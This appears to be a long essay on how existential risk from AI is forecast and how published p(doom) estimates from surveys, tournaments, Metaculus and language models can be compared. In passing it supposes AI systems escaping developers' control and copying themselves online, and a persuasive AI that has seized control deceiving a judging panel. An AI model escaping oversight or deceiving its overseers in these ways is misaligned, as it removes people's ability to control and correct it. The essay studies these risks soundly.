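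The temptation is small in money terms. If a full point of Brier score were worth $1,000, an honest report of 10% would cost the forecaster $10 if humanity survived, and an honest 1% would cost 10 cents. But the Brier score also gives little reward for getting small probabilities right. Even if forecasters could be paid whether or not humanity survived, someone who believed the XPT AI experts' 3% but reported the superforecasters' 0.38% would expect to lose only about 69 cents compared with reporting 3%.

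A single outcome would also settle little. The superforecasters' median forecast for all causes implies a 99% chance that humanity survives to 2100, and the experts' implies a 94% chance. If humanity survives, that will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

Prediction markets fail in a similar way. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100 is worthless to its owner whether or not humanity survives. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, is no better than any other safe investment that matures in 2100, since those also pay only if someone is there to collect. Its price would therefore depend on interest rates, and forecasters could learn almost nothing about extinction from it.

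Two people can partly avoid this problem with a loan. The optimist pays the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. Leaving interest aside, a pessimist who sees a 10% risk before the repayment date should be willing to repay up to $111. This could work over a few years. But over 74 years, a 10% risk adds only about 0.14% a year in interest, which would be hard to separate from guesses about inflation or the chance of default.

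Date questions have the same fault. A forecaster who has spread 10 percentage points over the years before 2100 can improve their expected score by moving them all to "later or never". If the question has no such option, a very late year is safest, because survivors can prove a forecast of 2045 wrong in 2046 but nobody can ever confirm that it was right. If a question asks for the date on the condition that extinction happens, every answer earns the same score. For example, Metaculus asks when the last human will die, assuming that an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. The question becomes void if that doesn't happen, and nobody will be alive to judge it if it does. Forecasters therefore have no reason to lie or to think hard about their answers.

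The fault is weaker for disasters with survivors. Let s be the chance that, after the event, someone is still able to score the forecasts and pay the winners. The best report is then

sq / (sq + 1 − q),

which is the probability of the event among the futures where scoring takes place. For a forecaster who believes 10%, the best report is 9.1% if s is 90%, 5.3% if s is 50% and 1.1% if s is 10%. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might well leave banks and research institutes working. One that left 4,000 people alive, an "extinction" by the XPT's definition, would not. If forecasters responded to these incentives, they would understate the worst disasters most, and the gap between their catastrophe and extinction forecasts would look wider than it is.

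In 2022 Karger and colleagues concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. They proposed adding "intersubjective" measures, which score people on how well they predict other people's judgments.

### Predicting the other group

The main intersubjective method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed for questions that nobody can resolve in time (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). The organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person by how close their answer is to the other group's median. If I expect the others to work hard and answer honestly, my best guess at their answer should be my best guess at the true answer. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others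 to choose it.

A lazy answer can also be a Schelling point. In an example from the 2021 paper, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Once they share any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. The paper shows that only the careful answer is stable if the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the work, the prize is large enough, and everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer. The last condition is hard to accept for existential risk, because the XPT's experts and superforecasters still differed sixfold on the risk of extinction after months of work.

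Forecasters also have a reason to report something other than their own estimate if they think the other group is biased. In the paper's formal model, someone who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, expects the other group to say 1%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth will report 2.8%. Karger and colleagues respond that forecasters with strong records will trust one another not to be biased. That may be true for elections, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

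Private information raises a similar problem, because evidence that the other group hasn't seen won't help anyone predict that group's answer. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Friends in different groups might also coordinate their answers, so another suggestion is to keep team membership anonymous.

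Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomised test. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier-style accuracy, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that their forecasts would not be scored and that prizes would be awarded at random. The median participant did about equally well under the two scoring methods and clearly worse in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, scoring for accuracy did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

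This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that it leads them to accurate forecasts of extinction, because extinction has no equivalent of the current oil price, which all participants can look up when forecasting prices a few weeks ahead.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and their scores depended on those predictions. Asking for the two answers separately reduces the pressure to conform, but it also means the score did not directly reward participants for reporting their own beliefs accurately.

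Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower risks, among both experts and superforecasters. The table compares the median forecasts of everyone in each group with those of the top-scoring fifth:

| Caused by AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth | All AI experts | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

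If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, this is a reason to prefer the lower numbers. But the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and did no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The top experts may have scored well simply because people tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who happened to share the superforecasters' low estimates would have found them easy to predict.

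### Letting a future panel decide

Another intersubjective approach is to have people judge the outcome later. One XPT question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. LEAP's question about AGI before 2100 similarly depends on what more than half of its panel will say. Forecasts of vague events can be scored this way, as long as readers remember that they are forecasts of people's judgments.

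LEAP's 23% for "rapid" AI progress, for example, was a forecast of panellists' votes, but Murphy and colleagues presented it as a plain probability when they released their first report on 10 November 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected on 20 November that a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't imply a 55% chance that he will win.

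The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the answers could be. Imagine a panellist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, they expect 86% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they still expect 20% to. They also put the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice at 90% in the first case and 20% in the second. Their best answers would be:

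| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by squared error) | 35% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by absolute error) | 20% |

The last two answers differ because squared error rewards reporting the mean of a forecaster's expectations, while absolute error rewards reporting the median. LEAP uses squared error, so a panellist who held these views about the panel and answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 5% likely.

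The objection is weaker for clear-cut events. The critic also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 51%, not 100% as the critic argued, because the average of a 51% chance that everyone says yes and a 49% chance that nobody does is 51%. The forecaster's best answer therefore matches their probability of the event if the panel will be unanimous and right, but not if the panel is likely to be split, as with "rapid progress".

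It isn't clear which question the panellists thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute had corrected the report by 2 December.

The institute defended asking about the panel because it would have no agreed way to score answers to a direct question about "rapid progress". Ezra Karger added that a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about everyone else. titotal replied that a single answer mixes someone's view of AI with their view of the panel. An answer of 50% might come from a person who is unsure about AI and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks its members will choose at random. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly, without scoring it,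 and then asking scored questions about the panel. That seems the better design. Karger also argued that the error didn't change the report's main findings, and titotal agreed.

Panels of judges could help score forecasts of outcomes such as disempowerment, which can't be settled by counting deaths, but only if the judges stay alive and independent. A very persuasive AI that had taken control might convince the panel that humanity was still in charge.

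In principle, panels could also divide a long wait into short ones. Forecasters in 2027 would predict the probability that a panel in 2032 will give to extinction by 2100, the 2032 panel would predict the answer of a panel in 2037, and so on. But each panel meets only if humanity has survived until then, so each prediction leaves out the risk of extinction in the five years before that meeting. If the hazard is constant and adds up to 10% by 2100, a forecaster in 2027 should expect the next panel to say 9.4%. A worse problem is that a panel meeting after 2100 will know that humanity survived and answer 0%. Forecasters who care only about their scores will anticipate this, so every panel back to 2027 will answer 0% too.

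### Events that people can check sooner

Organisers can avoid waiting by asking about indicators, nearer events that bear on the distant risk. A conditional tree links the two. The forecaster gives the probability of the indicator, then the risk of catastrophe with and without it. For example, someone might give a 20% chance that AI systems will escape their developers' control and copy themselves across the internet by 2030. They might put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 30% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't. Their total is

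0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%.

In 2030 the organisers can score the 20%, but they still can't score the 30% or the 5%. Someone could forecast every indicator perfectly and still be wrong about what the indicators mean. The tree is useful because it commits forecasters in advance to how much they will change their minds. A forecaster who said the risk would be 30% after the escape, but still says 10% once it has happened, should explain why.

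Good indicators are hard to find. The 2023 adversarial collaboration searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring its two groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best would have closed only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

A branch of a tree also doesn't show what causes what. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when a pandemic is bad. So a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that mandates save lives. Similarly, the risk from AI might be higher in worlds with an emergency treaty on AI, because governments would sign one only after something had frightened them.

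### The XPT's first results

The XPT's superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

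| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Other forecasters made the same mistake. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review of forecasts for MATH and MMLU, reports that first-year progress was already in the far tail of the distribution an earlier group had forecast.

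The XPT's participants erred in the other direction on climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The AI results are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, since people who expect slow progress will expect less danger by 2100. But different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of their disagreement with the experts. Even when the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was only 1%. Most of them evidently doubted that powerful AI would kill everyone, and the results of a maths competition can't show whether they were right.

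The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave different estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores. If those scores identified better forecasters, one might expect the people who did best on real events to give lower estimates too. With only 38 questions, though, the institute could easily have missed a modest relationship.

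Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both formulas do well on such questions. The no-change formula would also give human extinction a probability of 0%, and that forecast would score perfectly every year until extinction happened, so a good track record doesn't show that a forecast of extinction risk is sound.

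### Do forecasters need a reward?

These incentives matter less if people say what they think, and there is some evidence that they do. If forecasters were exploiting the scoring, their extinction forecasts would cluster at zero, but the XPT experts' median was 6%. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues received nothing extra for accuracy, and many of them also gave high risks.

Pay doesn't seem to explain how hard forecasters work, either. Murphy and colleagues pay experts about $167 for each LEAP survey and superforecasters about $83, yet the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on a survey, about twice as long as the median expert. LEAP also offers prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations, but people who forecast as a hobby are probably motivated more by curiosity and professional pride.

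The control group in the 2021 experiment is evidence against relying on sincerity. Its members had no obvious reason to lie about the price of oil, but their forecasts were worse than those of people who expected a score. They also spent less time on the survey, a median of 37 minutes compared with 41 and 44 in the two scored groups. Honest people can still be careless, and an unscored question about extinction gives them little reason to check their first guess.

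Few people have a reason to influence others with a forecast of the temperature on 30 June, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they care about the effect of their answer. A campaigner who believes the risk from AI is 10% might say 30% to get governments to act, while an executive with the same belief might say 1% to discourage them from intervening.

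## Can estimates from different sources be compared?

Most published estimates of existential risk are answers to slightly different questions. Before comparing two of them, a reader should write down eight things about each: the event, how severe it has to be, its cause, the time horizon, any conditions, the rule for dating the event, who answered, and which statistic summarizes the answers.

The table does this for a survey of people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field.

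| Item | Leaders' survey, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment |
| Severity | No definition of disempowerment |
| Cause | Any |
| Horizon | Before 2100 |
| Conditions | None stated |
| Dating rule | None stated |
| Respondents | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers |
| Statistic | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The question behind the 25% figure did not specify a cause, but many readers will take the figure as the risk from AI because the organisers published the results as a survey of AI safety leaders. One respondent was thinking mostly of the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation.

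Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One didn't count futures in which humans' considered preferences still have a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not make the future bad. So even the 59 answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, are only roughly comparable with one another.

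Critics pointed out that the organisers had chosen the guests partly because they held a particular set of views. One critic guessed that these views represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers agreed that the sample probably leans toward people who already take the risks seriously. The 25% estimate is therefore better evidence of what this community believes than of how large the risk is.

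The survey also asked when AGI would arrive, and the median answer for the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of total risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), with AGI dates accounting for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### Bounds that need no further assumptions

Estimates that answer different questions can still be compared if one event includes the other. The death of everyone can't be more likely than the death of at least 95% of humanity, which can't be more likely than the death of at least 10%. The risk by 2050 can't exceed the risk by 2100, and the risk from AI can't exceed the risk from all causes.

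The details of a definition can break this order. Humanity could gradually die out over two centuries without ever meeting the time limits in the Metaculus definition of near-extinction.

If the same people answer both questions consistently, the group's medians and means will follow the same order as each person's answers. If different people answer each question, as on Metaculus, the medians and means may not follow that order, even if everyone is consistent.

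Checking that a total is at least as large as each of its parts can also expose mistakes. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the creator of the Metaculus series, gives AI a 3.39% chance of causing near-extinction by 2100, but puts the total from all causes at about 1.9%. The separate figures add up to 3.66%, and the 1.9% is probably left over from June 2022, before the author updated the table.

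There is no such bound between the death of 10% of humanity and existential catastrophe, since either can happen without the other.

### From 95% to everyone

Any further conversion needs an assumption. A participant in the 2020 LessWrong thread made several to turn Metaculus forecasts into a forecast of extinction. The participant started with a 9.2% chance that more than 95% of people would die in a catastrophe by 2100, with AI contributing 7.3%.

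For AI, the participant lowered the figure to 6%. Metaculus users gave AI a 9.7% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity and, by then, a 7.5% chance of killing more than 95%. Because the probability fell only slightly between those thresholds, the participant expected another small fall between 95% and 100%.

The participant then assumed, on a weaker basis, a 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war and 0.4% from biological threats. For these dangers, the Metaculus forecasts fell much more steeply between 10% of people dying and 95% dying. The participant knew of good arguments that neither danger would kill everyone, but thought some of them were also reasons to doubt that 95% would die.

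Combining the three as independent risks gives a total of about 7.3%. To spread this total over the years, the participant used Metaculus forecasts of when an AI catastrophe would happen and, as a rough stand-in for nuclear war, when great powers would go to war. The participant guessed the dates for biological threats.

Metaculus also had a question about extinction by 2100, which stood at 2%. The participant found this hard to reconcile with a 7% chance of AI killing more than 95% of people, so they ignored the 2% figure.

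But the two forecasts are compatible if near-extinction usually leaves survivors who recover. For both 9.2% and 2% to be right, a disaster on that scale must have about a 22% chance of causing extinction, while the participant's figures imply about 79%. A year later, Metaculus users began forecasting something very close to this number, the chance of extinction after a fall below 400 million people. Their combined forecast in *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) has stood at 29% and, in October 2025, at 22%. Multiplying these by 9.2% gives 2.7% and 2.0%.

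This doesn't prove that 2% was right. The 22% covers a fall from any cause, and AI made up most of the 9.2%. A hostile AI would still be there after killing 95% of people, so it seems more likely than a war or a plague to kill the rest. The participant's 6% is defensible for someone who expects AI to do that. The estimate for the other causes is harder to defend. Subtracting AI from the original total leaves 1.9% for near-extinction, and the participant put extinction from those causes at 1.4%, nearly the same proportion as for AI.

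One reader replied that existential risk is broader than extinction, so this forecast was too low for the thread's question, and the participant agreed.

Newer Metaculus forecasts allow a longer calculation. In October 2025, the page for jzima's question about extinction showed a 33% chance of a 10% fall in population by 2100. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters give a 30% chance that AI will be the cause if there is a global catastrophe. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), they give a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe will reduce the population by at least 95% (this forecast has also stood at 30%). The chance of near-extinction from AI is then

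33% × 30% × 45% ≈ 4.5%.

Multiplying by 22% for the last step gives 1%, the same as Metaculus users' median direct estimate of the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the forecasts for the middle two steps range from 10% to 66.6% and from 13% to 86%. Multiplying the low ends gives a 0.4% chance of near-extinction, and multiplying the high ends gives 19%. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* warns that this exaggerates the uncertainty, because several extreme values seldom occur together. Still, the 4.5% estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

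Comparing a conditional date with a total risk requires an estimate of the probability that extinction happens at all. In one forecast on Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), the last death has a 50% chance of coming by March 2046 and a 75% chance of coming by January 2101. If the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is 1%, that is about three-quarters of the risk by 2300, which is therefore about 1.3%. Half of that, or about 0.7%, falls before March 2046.

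### The researchers' question, asked of other groups

In 2026, two teams reused the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

In March, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections in a public conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers from before and after the event.

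Kestin and Soares changed the question in two ways. They told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they had people choose from seven ranges instead of filling in an empty box. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range.

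The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of these people chose the same range both times. The median rose 20 points because people answered in ranges, so it could move only by a whole range.

Ranges also hide differences near zero, because every answer under 5% counts as 2.5%. This matters little for this audience, but it would be a serious problem in a survey of superforecasters, who often give estimates below 5%.

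The added assumption probably raised the answers too, since it rules out futures in which governments step in. Kestin and Soares give this as one reason for the gap between the audience and the researchers, along with the self-selected audience, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress. Their data can't separate the effects of these four factors.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question, word for word, in November. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The models' median was higher than the researchers', but their mean was lower. The researchers' answers also varied much more, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, compared with 3.5% to 15.8% for the models.

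Even here the match is imperfect. Kauk's prompt also described four ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which support theory suggests might raise the answers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrowed the spread a little, while each researcher answered once.

The 241 models are not comparable to 241 independent experts. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the 10% figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' training. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so a different mix of models would have given a different median.

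### Eight estimates side by side

The last column of the table shows which estimates answer the same question. It ignores differences between the respondents.

| Respondents | Event | Horizon | Condition | Median (mean) | Same question as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% (34%) | None |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | AI companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% (50.5%) | None |
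| Language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | 10% (10.2%) | AI researchers |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | 5% (16.2%) | Language models |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI-related death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% | None |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | Death of every human, any cause | 2100 | None | 1% | None |
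| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | None | 3% | XPT superforecasters |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | None | 0.38% | XPT AI experts |

Only two pairs of estimates are comparable. The estimates from the language models and the LEAP experts, and the low end of the range given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are all about 10%, but they measure different things. The models' estimate includes disempowerment without deaths, the LEAP experts' includes disasters that 90% of people survive, and Amodei's has no stated time frame.

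If each LEAP expert thinks rapid progress is the most dangerous scenario, nobody's overall estimate can be higher than their estimate for rapid progress, so the group's overall median can't be above its 10% median for that scenario. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% for the same kind of catastrophe in 2022, without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP experts therefore seem slightly less worried, despite four years of advances in AI, but this may be only because they are different people.

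Two surveys from 2021 show how much the choice of respondents and format can affect estimates. Both teams questioned people working on long-term AI risks, at some of the same organisations. One team asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median of 75 answers was 10%. The other asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them wanted, and the median of 44 answers was 30%. The second question excluded deliberate misuse, so it should arguably have produced a lower number than the first.

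MIRI staff, who tend to be pessimistic, made up 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation in the second survey, and only 2% in the first. But the second survey's median falls only to 26% when they and everyone who gave no affiliation are excluded. The answer format may explain more. The first survey offered a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. The second had a blank where respondents entered their own number. The second survey's organiser also worked at MIRI and had argued publicly that the risk was high, which may have influenced some respondents.

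### Medians, means and zeros

The choice of statistic can change a result as much as the choice of question. One analysis of the XPT used all 163 individual forecasts of extinction from AI, from superforecasters and every kind of expert, and excluded seven answers of exactly zero. It expressed the results as yearly risks. Converted back into totals for 2023 to 2100, they are:

| Statistic | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
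|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00009% |
| Geometric mean | 0.4% |
| Median | 1.0% |
| Mean | 8.9% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |

The mean is about 20 times the geometric mean, though both summarise the same answers. (The 8.9% comes from averaging the yearly risks first. Averaging the totals would give a somewhat lower figure.)

The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the answers, so it treats a change from 1% to 0.1% as being as large as one from 0.1% to 0.01%. It keeps a few people who answer 50% from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of influence to people who write very small numbers, perhaps without much thought about how many zeros to include. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, so the analyst had to exclude the seven answers of 0%, six of which came from superforecasters.

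The ordinary mean is instead sensitive to very high answers. But someone who thinks each participant is equally likely to be right should take the mean as their own estimate, which arguably makes it the better guide to how much to spend on prevention.

The gap between median and mean can be just as wide on Metaculus. On the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median of 70 forecasters was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%. Metaculus has also published forecasts weighted toward people with good track records. For near-extinction by 2100, these added up to 3.66%, while the ordinary community forecasts in the same series implied 12.16%.

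Neither the mean nor the median is the single correct choice, but both sides of a comparison should use the same one. Comparing the leaders' mean of 34% with the researchers' median of 5% makes the leaders look about seven times as worried. The ratio is five using medians for both groups and about two using means.

### When a number loses its label

Estimates often lose their definitions as writers repeat them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says that Ord put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six. Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, a broader category, over the hundred years from 2020. The paper quotes his definition in a footnote.

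Shortening the horizon makes a modest difference. If the annual risk is constant, one in six over 100 years becomes 13.6% over 80 years. Changing the event from existential catastrophe to extinction could matter far more, but we can't tell from Ord's one in six how much of the risk he assigned to extinction. The paper presents his figure as an estimate of extinction risk, when it is only an upper limit on that estimate.

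The same paper lists the personal estimates of well-known people alongside the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. The personal estimates come from one website, and most have no stated event or date. The paper also gives Paul Christiano's estimate as about 50%, presumably rounded from the 46% he gave for the broadest of his several outcomes.

None of this undermines Growiec and Prettner's main argument. They ask how much risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and decline to forecast the risk themselves. But a reader who cited the one in six from their paper would be attributing to Ord a forecast of extinction that he never made.

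### Databases of estimates

Two linked databases make it easier to trace a number back to its source. Beard, Rowe and Fox compiled the first, a set of 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, between 2017 and 2020 for their review of forecasting methods. Michael Aird, then at Convergence Analysis, created the second by combining the first with other estimates in a spreadsheet that anyone can add to. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes both.

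Aird wanted to reduce the field's dependence on a few famous numbers, especially the 19% from the 2008 Oxford survey. According to the appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox's paper, that survey had only 13 participants. Aird expected people to start repeating Ord's estimates just as uncritically.

The databases are good for finding estimates, but averaging the entries would be a mistake. Beard, Rowe and Fox included claims about extinction, the collapse of civilisation and smaller catastrophes, and some that specify no level of harm. Many entries concern only a hazard, such as an asteroid strike. Estimating the risk of extinction from a hazard also requires knowing how exposed and how vulnerable people would be.

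Estimates also rest on different assumptions about how much people will do to reduce risks. Beard, Rowe and Fox generally assume that estimates describe a world where people keep working to reduce risks about as much as they do now. Ord assumed that people would do more when he estimated the risk at one in six.

The entries are also not independent. Someone in the 2020 thread started with Ord's estimate and lowered it slightly, so counting both would count much of Ord's judgement twice. People who think the risk is negligible seldom publish a number, which probably biases any collection upward. CSER advises against combining estimates without reviewing how they might interact, and against repeating them as facts.

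### What wording can't explain

A few assumptions make it possible to estimate how much of a disagreement comes from differences between the questions. The leaders' median of 25% is about eight times the XPT AI experts' 3%, but the leaders' figure includes disempowerment. In a discussion of the leaders' survey, one AI safety researcher gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. The researcher mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover has about a 25% chance of leading to extinction within the following 300 years. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance that such a takeover happens and leads to extinction in that period.

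If the leaders' 25% covers only AI takeovers and divides in the same way, their estimate for extinction is about 6%. The gap with the XPT's AI experts then shrinks from eightfold to twofold, so most of it could be due to the definition. The gap with the superforecasters' 0.38% shrinks from 66-fold to 16-fold, but no plausible change in definition would close it.

The XPT's participants all answered the same question about extinction from AI, yet the 95th percentile of their forecasts was almost 400,000 times the 5th. Some of that spread may come from careless use of small numbers, but at the upper end people clearly disagreed about what AI will do.

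Even estimates made with the same method can disagree. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe two analyses of the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements, to find the beliefs behind disagreements about AI risk. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that humans can always switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

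Safety researchers and other academics disagree about AI itself, and a better definition of existential catastrophe wouldn't settle that. When asked on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that people can always turn off badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics 2.93. They agreed more on what to do, since 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

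Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its arguments. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest.

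The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and the sample included roughly ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship where Field did the work. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to study it. Reading a short article about AI risk did not clearly change respondents' views.

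The Harvard results fit Field's explanation a little better. Among people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates after the event, while none of the ten self-described experts did. But the audience had come to hear about a book predicting extinction, and before the talk the newcomers were about as worried as everyone else.

The 2023 adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence that unfamiliarity is not the main cause, because its skeptics spent weeks reading and debating the case for concern and barely changed their estimates.
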